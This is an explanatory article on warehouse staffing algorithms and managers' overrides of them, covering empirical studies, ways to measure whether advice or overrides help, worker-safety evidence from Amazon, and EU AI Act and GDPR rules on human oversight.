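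The researchers trained a program to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instruction for those packages in advance instead of trying to make packers obey. They randomly assigned orders to the original software or the new version. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The experiment shows that a company can use overrides to improve its advice, but not what would have happened if Alibaba had forbidden them.

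Applied to staffing, the same approach would look for situations in which managers regularly refuse to move workers. If they almost always refuse to release packers in the last 20 minutes before a truck leaves, the software could stop recommending such moves or take the deadline into account. But a model that predicts overrides will predict refusals whether managers are hoarding workers or using good judgment, so somebody has to check whether the refusals helped before building them into the advice.

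Overrides can also be harmful on average but useful in some cases. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment with a car parts retailer in which merchants' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides increased profitability for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products.

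This is probably because software has little sales history for a growing product, so the merchant's knowledge of the market adds more. For a mature product, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows. If warehouses are similar, a manager's overrides should be most useful in the first weeks of a new process or machine, and least useful in routine work with years of comparable records. A company that reported only the average effect would miss this difference and might ban the overrides that help.

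Using discretion also takes time. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could read scans out of queue order. The doctors tended to group similar cases or start with those they expected to finish quickly, and both habits lowered their productivity. Reading similar cases in a row helped when the queue happened to supply them that way, but when doctors chose the order themselves, the time spent searching for the next case outweighed the benefit. A manager who spends four minutes improving an adequate recommendation may likewise lose more than the improvement is worth.

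### Private information and local targets

Managers may override a recommendation because they have relevant information that the software lacks, or because the recommended action would hurt their own area's results even though it would help the warehouse as a whole. These two kinds of override can look identical in the records.

Suppose the software recommends moving a packer to sorting for the next hour. The worker would prevent $80 of delays at sorting, compared with an average of $50 at packing, so the move would save the building $30. But a manager whose bonus depends only on packing has a reason to keep the worker, because the bonus reflects the $50 loss at packing and not the $80 gain at sorting. Now suppose the manager also knows that a large batch of fragile orders is about to arrive, which raises the value of keeping the packer to $120. Rejecting the move now saves the building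 $40. The log records the same rejection in both cases.

It can be hard to tell whether managers override a recommendation out of self-interest or because they know something the software doesn't. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of products and stores at a supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved the software's recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. The researchers' analysis suggested that these changes improved on the software's orders, which ignored the cost of handling goods in the store. The changes also made work easier for the managers' own staff, so they could have looked like a refusal to cooperate. The researchers then used the managers' behavior to design better order advice. They inferred the managers' reasons from the pattern of orders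 and did not test them in an experiment.

Evidence from hiring is less favorable to managers. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that began using a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still choose applicants with lower scores over those with higher ones, but those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers had made these exceptions mostly because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

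The direction of overrides gives a clue to their cause. Private information should sometimes lead a packing manager to release more workers than the software recommends, and sometimes fewer. If a manager almost always releases fewer, a local target is a likely explanation, although software that always underestimates the work in that area would produce the same pattern. Research on demand forecasts also supports looking at direction. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) used more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply chain companies and found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic about sales. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. People probably made large changes when they had a specific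 reason, and small ones when they only wanted some say in the forecast.

A manager who has private information may still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) gave online participants an algorithm's demand forecasts for 20 products and some information the algorithm didn't have. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not their information was valuable for that product. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 parcels and the manager expects 1,400. A manager who always splits the difference will plan for 1,200. That is too few if an unrecorded truck is about to bring another 400 parcels, and probably too many if the manager has only a hunch.

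This habit increased forecasting errors by 20 to 61 percent. It can also explain why the same person sometimes follows bad advice and sometimes rejects good advice. In a second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25 percent, because they could see what it had left out. A staffing screen could do the same with a line such as "Does not include equipment faults or late trucks". Knowing about a broken label printer would then give a manager a reason to override, but knowing about a long sorting queue alone would not.

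When local targets are the problem, the company can change them. It could judge the packing manager on the building's output, or credit packing for the hours it lends to sorting. In the example above, a manager whose bonus depended on the whole building's output would release the packer when the move gained $30 and keep the packer when it lost $40, whereas enforcing the recommendations would make both moves happen.

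### When managers may not override

One good argument for enforcing recommendations is that the moves in a staffing plan often depend on each other. Suppose the software recommends sending Ana from packing to sorting and Ben from the dock to packing. If the packing manager keeps Ana but accepts Ben, packing has one person too many, the dock has lost someone and sorting has gained nobody. The plan might have worked without the override, but the dock manager may conclude that the software is useless. Amazon also claimed in one document that it could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, a separate issue that the next section discusses.

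Amazon had already limited managers' discretion in 2019, when it told managers at Kent to rely on AutoFlow. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there at the time, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He said his team would have done better than the software, and that this was hard to accept.

Preventing managers from overriding the system is a coherent strategy if its mistakes cause small losses and the engineers learn from them. AutoFlow improved, but it isn't clear whether the improvement made up for the losses, or whether the engineers could have learned while managers were still allowed to override it. At Alibaba, researchers improved the packing software by studying how people departed from its recommendations.

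Some of the troubleshooting also moved out of the building. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amazon once had someone at each warehouse to deal with software problems, but by 2021 staff at an office in Tempe, Arizona, monitored a handful of warehouses at a time. Such a team can compare buildings and notice a fault that affects all of them, but it can't see that the packers at one station are waiting for labels.

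Amazon's retail offices, which order the goods the warehouses store, went further over a longer period. According to Reworked, Amazon first added demand forecasts to the tools its vendor managers used, and the managers considered them in their own decisions. In 2015 it renamed the initiative Hands off the Wheel. Senior executives then set high targets for the share of decisions that employees should leave entirely to the system.

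The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that at first, an Amazon manager who heard from a brand about an upcoming advertising campaign could easily increase the order to meet extra demand that the algorithm would not forecast. As the forecasts improved, the company discouraged such changes. Anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and the push to automate made employees reluctant to try. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, recalled that the company saw expensive employees spending a lot of time on work that it thought software should do.

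The advertising campaign is a clear case of private information, and a rule that discourages all overrides also discourages those based on such information. Requiring a justification may even discourage good overrides more than bad ones, because an employee protecting a local target has more reason to fill in the form than a busy employee who gains little from correcting an order. A quick way to report the missing fact, such as a button for a campaign or a broken printer, would capture it without letting the employee change the number directly.

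Hard enforcement would also make managers responsible for decisions they don't control. If the software moves two sorters and packages miss their truck, the shipping manager may have to explain a decision made by someone else's program. Shopifreaks notes the difficulty of asking managers to trust the software's decisions while holding them accountable for the results. Managers could still influence the outcome by recording a sorter as support staff, telling workers to take their time over a move, or messaging an engineer to ask for the system to be turned off. An open override at least leaves a record that the company can study. If managers turn to hidden ones instead, recorded interventions will fall, as Amazon wanted, but the software will be working from worse data.

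## How to tell whether the advice or the override was right

When a system recommends moving a packer to sorting, the manager either accepts or refuses, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Even complete and accurate records would not show this, because they can only contain what happened.

Courts have the same problem. A judge who demands cash bail doesn't find out whether the arrested person would have committed a crime if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A company usually can't prove that a particular override was right, but it can find out whether advice or overrides help on average by comparing many similar situations in which people made different decisions.

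### Why the usual figures mislead

The acceptance rate, or the share of recommendations that managers follow, measures how closely decisions match the advice, but not whether the advice improves them. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges a formula's recommendation, based largely on age and criminal history, in a random selection of bail hearings. Judges made the same choice as the formula in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw its recommendation and 69.9 percent when they did not, but the rate of wrong decisions stayed the same.

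The override rate has the same flaw, since it is just the share of recommendations that managers don't accept.

Output per hour depends on much more than staffing. A building that can handle 5,400 parcels an hour but has orders for only 5,000 will ship 5,000 with or without the recommended move. Hiding packers' hours in the time records also makes output per packing hour look higher.

As in shadow mode, a correct forecast of a long queue can look like a false alarm because the manager acted in time to prevent it. Engineers who retrain the forecasting program on such records may teach it that long queues clear by themselves. They can avoid this by recording the staffing level each forecast assumed and scoring the forecast only if that level stayed the same. Even then, the scores will come mostly from warnings that managers chose to ignore.

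### One thousand recommendations

In this example, 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right. A manager accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The manager accepted 855 right recommendations and rejected 20 wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a good outcome, that makes 875 good decisions. Accepting everything would have produced 900, even though the manager's acceptance rate of 93.5 percent looks healthy. Another manager with the same rate could make anywhere from 835 to 965 good decisions, depending on which 65 recommendations that manager rejected.

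Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the manager catches, and r the share of right ones that the manager rejects. Review increases the number of good decisions when

w × c > (1 − w) × r

Here 0.1 × c must exceed 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the manager would have to catch more than 45 percent of the errors but catches only 20 percent.

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a manager's overrides to improve the results. If 98 percent of recommendations are right and the manager still rejects 5 percent of those, the manager loses 49 good decisions per thousand recommendations and can gain at most 20, by catching every error.

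A count of decisions treats all mistakes as equally costly. This manager's review prevents 20 followed errors but causes 45 missed improvements, so it saves more than it loses if a followed error costs more than 45 / 20 = 2.25 times as much as a missed improvement. For instance, if a followed error costs $300 and a missed improvement costs $100, the review saves $6,000 and loses $4,500.

It is hard to say whether this manager trusts the software too much or too little. Of the 125 bad decisions, 80 came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. But the manager would have done better by accepting all the advice, which looks like under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published experiments. They resolve it by separating two losses, one from following advice too often or too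 rarely and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad.

A simplified version of their method can be applied to the example. Someone who also rejected 65 recommendations, but only wrong ones, would make 965 good decisions. The manager therefore lost 35 good decisions by rejecting too few recommendations and another 90 by rejecting the wrong ones. Telling this manager to override more often would do little good without better evidence about which recommendations to reject. The full method counts only cases where the person and the software disagree, and it compares the results with the best possible given the available information, which is usually less than perfect.

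Guo and colleagues also measure how large the losses are. Choosing a move that adds 265 parcels an hour over one that adds 270 is a mistake, but too small to justify redesigning the software.

### Amazon's argument for enforcement

News outlets report slightly different versions of Amazon's claim about measuring an algorithm's accuracy. According to IT之家, Amazon said it could not do this meaningfully without an enforcement mechanism, while Newmoney.gr says it could not do so without applying the algorithm's decisions. The second version is close to self-evident, since nobody can see what a move achieves unless someone makes it, but it doesn't require a ban on overrides.

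The argument is partly right. Managers choose which recommendations to follow, so the ones they accept may be the easy ones. When a plan contains several moves that depend on each other and managers carry out only half of them, the results are weak evidence about the plan. The more recommendations managers reject, the less anyone can learn about how the software would do alone. If the company could later check which of the 935 accepted recommendations in the example were right, it would find that 855 were. The 65 rejected ones could all be wrong or all be right, so the software's true score would lie between 855 and 920 out of 1,000. If managers had rejected 400, the range would be 400 wide and almost useless.

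However, requiring managers to follow every recommendation doesn't by itself show whether the software's choices are better than theirs, because the company sees only the results of the software's choices. It might learn that the building shipped 5,300 parcels an hour, but not how many it would have shipped under the managers' choices.

According to both retellings, Amazon also called enforcement its most effective mechanism. To show that, Amazon would need to compare its results with those of similar operations where managers could override recommendations, and neither account mentions such a comparison. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports the more modest view that recommendations can't bring the expected benefits if nobody follows them, which is true but assumes the benefits are real.

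The bail trial shows that a company can sometimes evaluate software without letting it decide. Judges made every decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues did not know how some of the formula's choices would have turned out. They calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judges, measured by either missed court dates or new violent crime. However, staffing moves affect each other, while bail decisions are mostly separate.

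### Withholding advice at random

To find out whether advice helps managers, a company can withhold some of it at random. The software calculates a recommendation every time, but a random draw determines whether the manager sees it. The manager makes the decision either way.

For example, a warehouse could apply the trial's method to a sorting buffer, with 1,000 situations in each group. The manager can leave the staffing unchanged or move someone to sorting.

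| What happened | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing unchanged, buffer overflowed | 100 | 40 |
| Staffing unchanged, buffer coped | 600 | 610 |
| Manager moved someone | 300 | 350 |

With advice, managers missed 60 fewer overflows. Nobody can count the needless moves directly, because nobody knows which buffers would have coped without the move. But random assignment means that about the same number of buffers would have coped in both groups. Managers with advice left 10 more of these alone, so they must have made 10 fewer needless moves. In total, the advice prevented 70 wrong decisions per thousand:

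change in wrong decisions = (40 − 100) − (610 − 600) = −70

This method counts a move as correct if the buffer would otherwise have overflowed, even if the worker arrived too late to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what happens after the intervention. A warehouse should therefore measure output as well.

The method has two other requirements that a warehouse could easily violate. First, the advice must affect the buffer only through the manager's decision. Sorters who see the warning on a screen and speed up would violate this. Second, advice in one situation must not influence the next. A manager who gets a warning about sorting at 2:00 will probably still be watching it at 2:15, even if the software then shows nothing. To make this less likely, the researchers in the bail trial used only first arrests. A warehouse can't do the same,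 because each situation develops from the one before.

Running the software in shadow mode, with its advice hidden from the manager, can make a trial smaller because it shows where the two disagree, and only those cases need testing. The manager would record a choice before seeing the advice, and if the two choices differed and both were safe, a random draw would decide between them. The company could then compare cases that followed the software with cases that followed the manager, which it can't do if it always enforces the software's choice. Managers would need a way to opt out when they knew about a problem such as a broken printer, and the company would have to count those cases separately.

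### Switching a whole building on and off

Trials that give advice to one area and not another can be badly misleading, because workers moved to one area have to come from another. For example, suppose two sorting lines each handle 5,000 parcels an hour, and the software advises only the manager of line A. The manager follows its recommendation and borrows workers from line B, so line A rises to 5,300 and line B falls to 4,700. The advised line now handles 600 more parcels an hour than the other, but the building's total is still 10,000.

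A switchback experiment avoids this by turning the advice on or off for the whole building at once. The company divides the week into blocks of, say, two hours and randomly chooses which blocks have advice. It then compares the building's total output with and without advice.

The effects of one block can carry over into the next. If a manager moves a worker on the system's advice at 1:55 and the advice is turned off at 2:00, the worker is still at the new station. Analysts can leave out the first half hour of each block or use longer blocks, but either choice gives them less data.

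A company can estimate in advance how long the experiment needs to run. Suppose output per block has a standard deviation of 8 percent and the company wants to detect a gain of 2 percent. A common rule of thumb gives

blocks per condition = 16 × (8 / 2)² = 256

At eight blocks a day, comparing two conditions takes 64 days. If the company compares the same hours on the same weekdays and this halves the unexplained variation, it needs 64 blocks per condition, or 16 days in total. Neighboring blocks tend to resemble each other, so both figures are probably too low.

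The experiment could have a third condition in which managers must make the moves the software recommends, with an off switch in the building. This would show Amazon what its algorithm achieves when managers follow it, and whether their freedom to override it raises or lowers output. However, managers would know which condition they were in, and some might delay a move until the compulsory block ended.

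### Reasons for overrides, and evidence from logs

Experiments show average effects, but they don't explain why managers reject the advice. To record why, the software can show managers a short list of reasons to choose from at each override. The best reasons to list are ones that somebody can check later.

| Reason the manager selects | Later check |
|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Maintenance ticket or sensor record |
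| Worker unavailable | Break, absence or training record |
| Truck or order priority changed | Departure times and order records |
| Move already under way | Later scans at the new station |
| Area needs the worker | Queue and output over the next hour |

An override can be wrong even when the manager's reason for it is true. The printer may have been broken, for example, but moving a packer might still have helped. A manager in a hurry may also select whatever is at the top of the list of reasons, so the software should change the order and include "other". It can also ask for a reason after a random sample of acceptances, so that refusing advice isn't harder than accepting it.

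Reasons also help analysts interpret past records. Managers may override mostly when conditions are bad, which can make good overrides look harmful. In this example, each figure is the average number of parcels shipped in the following hour.

| Conditions | Advice accepted | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5,600 (900 cases) | 5,650 (100 cases) |
| Breakdown | 4,400 (100 cases) | 4,500 (100 cases) |
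| All | 5,480 | 5,075 |

Output was higher after overrides than after acceptances, both in normal conditions and during breakdowns. Overall output was 405 parcels an hour lower after overrides, but that comparison is misleading because half the overrides happened during breakdowns, when output was lower, compared with only a tenth of the acceptances.

Separating the cases in this way works only if the breakdowns are in the records. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness. It means that once the analysis accounts for the recorded conditions, nothing else that affects the outcome also affects who gets the advice or who follows it. The assumption is hard to meet in a warehouse, where managers often override for reasons that aren't in the records.

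The records must also contain both choices under similar conditions, which statisticians call overlap. If managers always refuse to release packers just before a truck leaves, the records have no accepted recommendations to compare with those refusals. Strictly enforcing the recommendations would leave no new overrides to study.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can also compare past situations with and without advice if these assumptions hold. The company then has to estimate the chance that a manager saw the advice, which it would know in an experiment.

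### Test recommendations with known errors

A company can also insert a few recommendations it knows are wrong and record whether managers catch them. One test might swap two work rates, and another might use a staffing count from an hour ago. The share that managers catch is a direct estimate of c in the break-even formula. With about 95 tests, or roughly five for each of 20 managers, the company could estimate a catch rate near 45 percent to within 10 percentage points.

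The tests must also include right recommendations, because a manager who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Experts can review some ordinary recommendations in advance and agree on which are clearly right. The share of the clearly right ones that managers refuse gives an estimate of r.

Planted errors could do harm if they sent workers to the wrong place. When a manager accepts one, the software should block it before any worker gets a message and immediately tell the manager that it was a test. Engineers should confirm that this works when the network is slow or the manager uses a radio instead of the screen. No test should propose a dangerous move or appear during an emergency. The company should also keep planted errors out of the data it uses to train the software.

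The tests involve some deception even if nobody moves, so it seems fairer to tell managers beforehand that there will be occasional tests and how the company will use the results. Punishing individuals for their results would give managers a reason to refuse any recommendation that looks odd, and five tests provide very little evidence about one person.

Frequent tests also change the behavior they are meant to measure. If 2 percent of real recommendations are wrong and the company plants errors in another 2 percent, managers will see about twice as many mistakes and may become more careful. Drills away from the floor avoid interrupting work or putting workers at risk, but they don't show how managers check recommendations while handling other problems, such as clearing a jam.

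### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have developed more detailed measures for cases with known answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed standard. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Trust questionnaires don't show this either, because people can report high trust in a system that just agrees with them.

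*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, a measure of how far people move toward numerical advice. If a manager plans to move one worker, the software suggests four and the manager then moves two, the weight is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or one third. This measures how much the advice influenced the manager, not whether the manager's judgment was good.

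Two other measures use the choice a person makes before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first choices that people correct after seeing right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first choices that people keep after seeing wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses both, and leaves out cases where the person's first choice matched the system's advice, because those cases don't clearly show reliance.

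For example, suppose a manager disagrees with the software in 50 test cases. The software is right in 40 of these, and the manager switches to its answer in 30, so relative AI reliance is 75 percent. The manager's first choice is right in the other 10, but the manager keeps it in only 4, so relative self-reliance is 40 percent. The manager switched in 36 of the 50 cases, or 72 percent, but a reader couldn't tell from that rate alone that 6 of the switches replaced a right choice with a wrong one.

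A warehouse should be cautious about comparing its own scores with published ones. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and that most research in the field uses tasks with a fixed right answer. The studies also examined over-reliance more than under-reliance, and few tracked how people's reliance changed over time. A manager who has used the same recommender for a year could behave quite differently from someone who started using it an hour ago.

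## Safety of the workers who are moved, and what the law requires

A recommended move can raise output and still harm the people who carry it out or stay behind. In the packing example, moving one packer to sorting adds 270 parcels an hour, a 5 percent rise in output, so it would count as a success in a switchback experiment. But it also removes most of the packers' slack. Before the move, each of the 30 packers handles 180 parcels an hour out of a possible 200 and is idle for about six minutes an hour. Afterwards, 29 packers share 5,670 parcels an hour. Each handles about 196, almost 9 percent more than before, and is idle for only a little over a minute.

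A program that counts only parcels treats the six minutes as waste. Over a ten-hour shift they add up to an hour of recovery, compared with about 13 minutes after the move. Scheduled breaks stay the same, so the manager sees only that output has improved.

### What the output figure hides

Some jobs need two people for safety rather than speed. If one worker can get a 60-pound television onto a cart in 30 seconds, software that measures only output will classify the second worker as spare and recommend moving that person elsewhere. The remaining worker then has to lift alone or wait for help and fall behind.

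The person who moves also takes on new risks. Someone who last drove a forklift a year ago may still have a valid certificate, so the software's safety limits would allow the move. If the software always picks the fastest sorter among the packers, it will pick the same person nearly every time. Each request looks reasonable by itself, and managers see only the requests from their own shifts.

A manager judged on output has little reason to look for injuries among workers who are moved between tasks. Strained backs and shoulders often develop over weeks of repetition, and by then nobody can tell which of several hundred moves contributed.

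### Pace and injuries at Amazon

The most detailed public evidence on pace and injuries comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report that the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee wrote for its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the past seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry.

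Both figures can be true because the industry average includes Amazon. If half the workers in an industry have six injuries per 100 and the other half have three, the average is 4.5. The first group's rate is then 33 percent above the average and twice the second group's rate.

The report's account of Amazon's internal research bears more directly on staffing software. In 2020 a team called Project Soteria began studying the causes of warehouse injuries. It found that two pandemic policies, pausing discipline for workers who missed speed requirements and giving workers more time off, both lowered the risk of injury. The team asked to keep the policies, but senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity" and late deliveries. They then told the team to look for ways to maximize productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later the team again linked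 speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace, which Amazon also rejected.

In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. It also developed a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it.

Amazon rejected the Senate report as factually wrong and based on selective, outdated information. A second internal team had audited Soteria's work and suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty" instead, and Amazon repeatedly told the committee that this second analysis was accurate. There are also reasons for caution about the report. Its staff relied heavily on 135 interviews with workers who came forward, partly because Amazon supplied only 285 documents. The pandemic changed much else in the warehouses while Soteria's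 two policies were in force, which makes their effect harder to isolate. But even if frailty explains some injuries, an employer that knows some workers are more easily hurt has more reason to limit the pace of their work.

The same month, Amazon settled a set of federal ergonomics cases. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement*, the government withdrew its ergonomics citations at nine sites. It kept one, at a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, and raised the penalty there from $15,625 to $145,000. That citation concerned workers who sorted televisions on the outbound dock, where Amazon had not sufficiently implemented its own policies on sliding techniques, pallet jacks and team lifts.

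The agreement requires each site to assess its ergonomic risks every year, and again whenever a change to a work process increases them. Using a recommender that routinely leaves fewer people at a station could be such a change, though the agreement doesn't mention staffing software. The agreement also requires ergonomics training for new employees, but its training terms don't cover someone who changes stations mid-shift. The two-year agreement is due to expire in December 2026 unless the parties extend it.

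Amazon also says in the agreement that algorithms at its fulfillment centers make work safer by directing workers to pick and stow products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where reaching and lifting are easier on the body.

Amazon's March 2025 safety update reported that its worldwide recordable injury rate had fallen by 34 percent in five years. This is consistent with the Senate report, since a company's rate can fall a long way and still be higher than its competitors'. Neither set of figures separates the effect of staffing advice from other causes of injury, so nobody knows whether recommenders have made warehouse work safer or more dangerous.

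### Rotation, and whether workers find the software fair

Amazon says it aims to use Eluna for ergonomic rotations, which would use the same kind of software to protect workers. Elderwand's limit shows how this could work. If a picker should make no more than 1,500 picks in a shift and makes 200 an hour, the software could count the picks and recommend a different task after seven and a half hours.

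Rotating workers between tasks helps only if the new task rests the muscles that the old one strained. Moving someone from packing to sorting may just replace one kind of lifting with another. *Job rotation designed to prevent musculoskeletal disorders and control risk in manufacturing industries* (Padula et al., 2017) reviewed studies from manufacturing and found only weak evidence that rotation prevents these disorders.

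Rotation can also conflict with output. If the picker is the fastest person at that station, a program that maximizes throughput will recommend keeping them there. Amazon hasn't published how Eluna would choose between the two goals, or any results from rotation.

There is better evidence on whether workers accept assignments from software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half the pickers got their lists of items from a machine and half from a person, but the same rule determined every list. Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked about 16 to 18 percent more efficiently. A second field experiment with other workers gave similar results.

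A likely reason is that workers suspect a person, but not a machine, of giving friends the easy lists. If the manager chooses who moves, the others may therefore see favoritism even when the manager is protecting someone with an injury. However, the experiment measured how fair the process seemed, and the assignments themselves were no fairer. Workers who trust a machine may be slower to object when it keeps giving one of them the heaviest work. Picking up a list is also a smaller matter than being ordered to leave your team halfway through a shift.

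### One move under the EU's AI Act

The law treats the recommendation "move two people from packing to sorting" differently from "move Ana and Ben, who sort fastest". The EU's AI Act would apply if a company used such a system in a European warehouse, and most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk.

Point 4 of the Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses in employment, which include recruitment; decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of work; monitoring and evaluating workers; and allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A system that recommends moving two packers but lets the manager choose which ones probably falls outside this last category. If the system names Ana and Ben because of their past sorting speeds, it falls within the category because it allocates tasks based on individual behavior.

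Some systems are harder to classify, such as one that names whichever worker holds the right certificate. Adding a feature can also change a system's classification. If a system that recommends moving two people also ranks every packer by speed, it monitors performance, which makes it high-risk even if its recommendation names no one.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and meets at least one of four conditions.

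| Exemption in Article 6(3) | Warehouse software that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sends workers the assignments that a manager has already made |
| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Rewords a manager's shift plan so that it is clearer |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review | Reports that a manager always moves the same person |
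| Prepares for a later assessment | Lists everyone with a current forklift certificate |

The exemptions never cover a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. A program that estimates how fast Ana will sort does this, so it is high-risk even if a manager approves every move. Its developer therefore cannot claim the last exemption on the ground that the program only prepares the manager's decision.

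Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak because a developer could meet it on paper with a written warning, even if no manager reads it, and there is evidence that general warnings achieve little.

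The power to disregard the output matters more here. Hard enforcement of named moves, as in Amazon's planning documents for its US buildings, would be difficult to reconcile with Article 14 if the manager could not refuse a move. An off switch that only a distant product team controls would probably not be enough either, unless that team could oversee each case.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the employer. The employer must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Last month's average packing rate might fail that test on a day when the printer is broken. An employer that counts overrides against its managers may struggle to show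 that those managers have real authority. A company that builds such a system for its own warehouses, as Amazon does, has the duties of both developer and deployer.

All these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives employers a reason to launch early.

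### When a manager's approval counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

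A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for employers to argue that a manager's click on "approve" keeps a staffing decision from being solely automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

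A manager who approves 98 percent of named moves within seconds is in much the same position as the banks. However, the judges worried that people would have no protection if the agency held the information and the bank made the decision, whereas in a warehouse a single employer does both. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the approval is a formality. If 98 percent of the advice is right, a careful manager will accept about 98 percent of it. European data protection authorities ask whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Planted test errors would therefore be useful legal evidence as well as a measure of reliance, because catching most of them would show that the manager checks the advice before approving it.

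The second condition, that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, is harder to meet. An hour at a different station is unlikely to affect someone as much as being refused a loan, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover most individual staffing moves, even when nobody reviews them. The case for coverage is stronger if the software sends the same person to the heaviest station every day, or if the moves reduce someone's pay.

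Penalties can be large where the law on automated decisions applies. In *Décisions automatisées*, the French data protection authority CNIL announced a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions. Uber's platform, which connects drivers with passengers, is very different from a warehouse with managers on the floor, so the case doesn't settle how the law treats staffing advice.

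### The records used to choose people

Other parts of the GDPR apply to any system that uses personal data, however small the decision. They still apply if ID numbers replace names. Amazon's experimental staffing program used anonymized IDs, but a live version would have to tell a particular worker to move, so someone would need a way to match the ID to that worker.

The best-known warehouse case concerns the kind of records that a recommender might use to choose which workers to move. In January 2024, the French regulator CNIL announced a €32 million fine against Amazon France Logistique. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024), CNIL found that Amazon's tracking of scanner inactivity was illegal and its measurement of scanning speed excessive, and objected to how much of this data Amazon kept on every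 employee. CNIL reasoned that a supervisor who wants to help or reassign someone doesn't need every detail of the past month's scans, because live data and weekly summaries would be enough.

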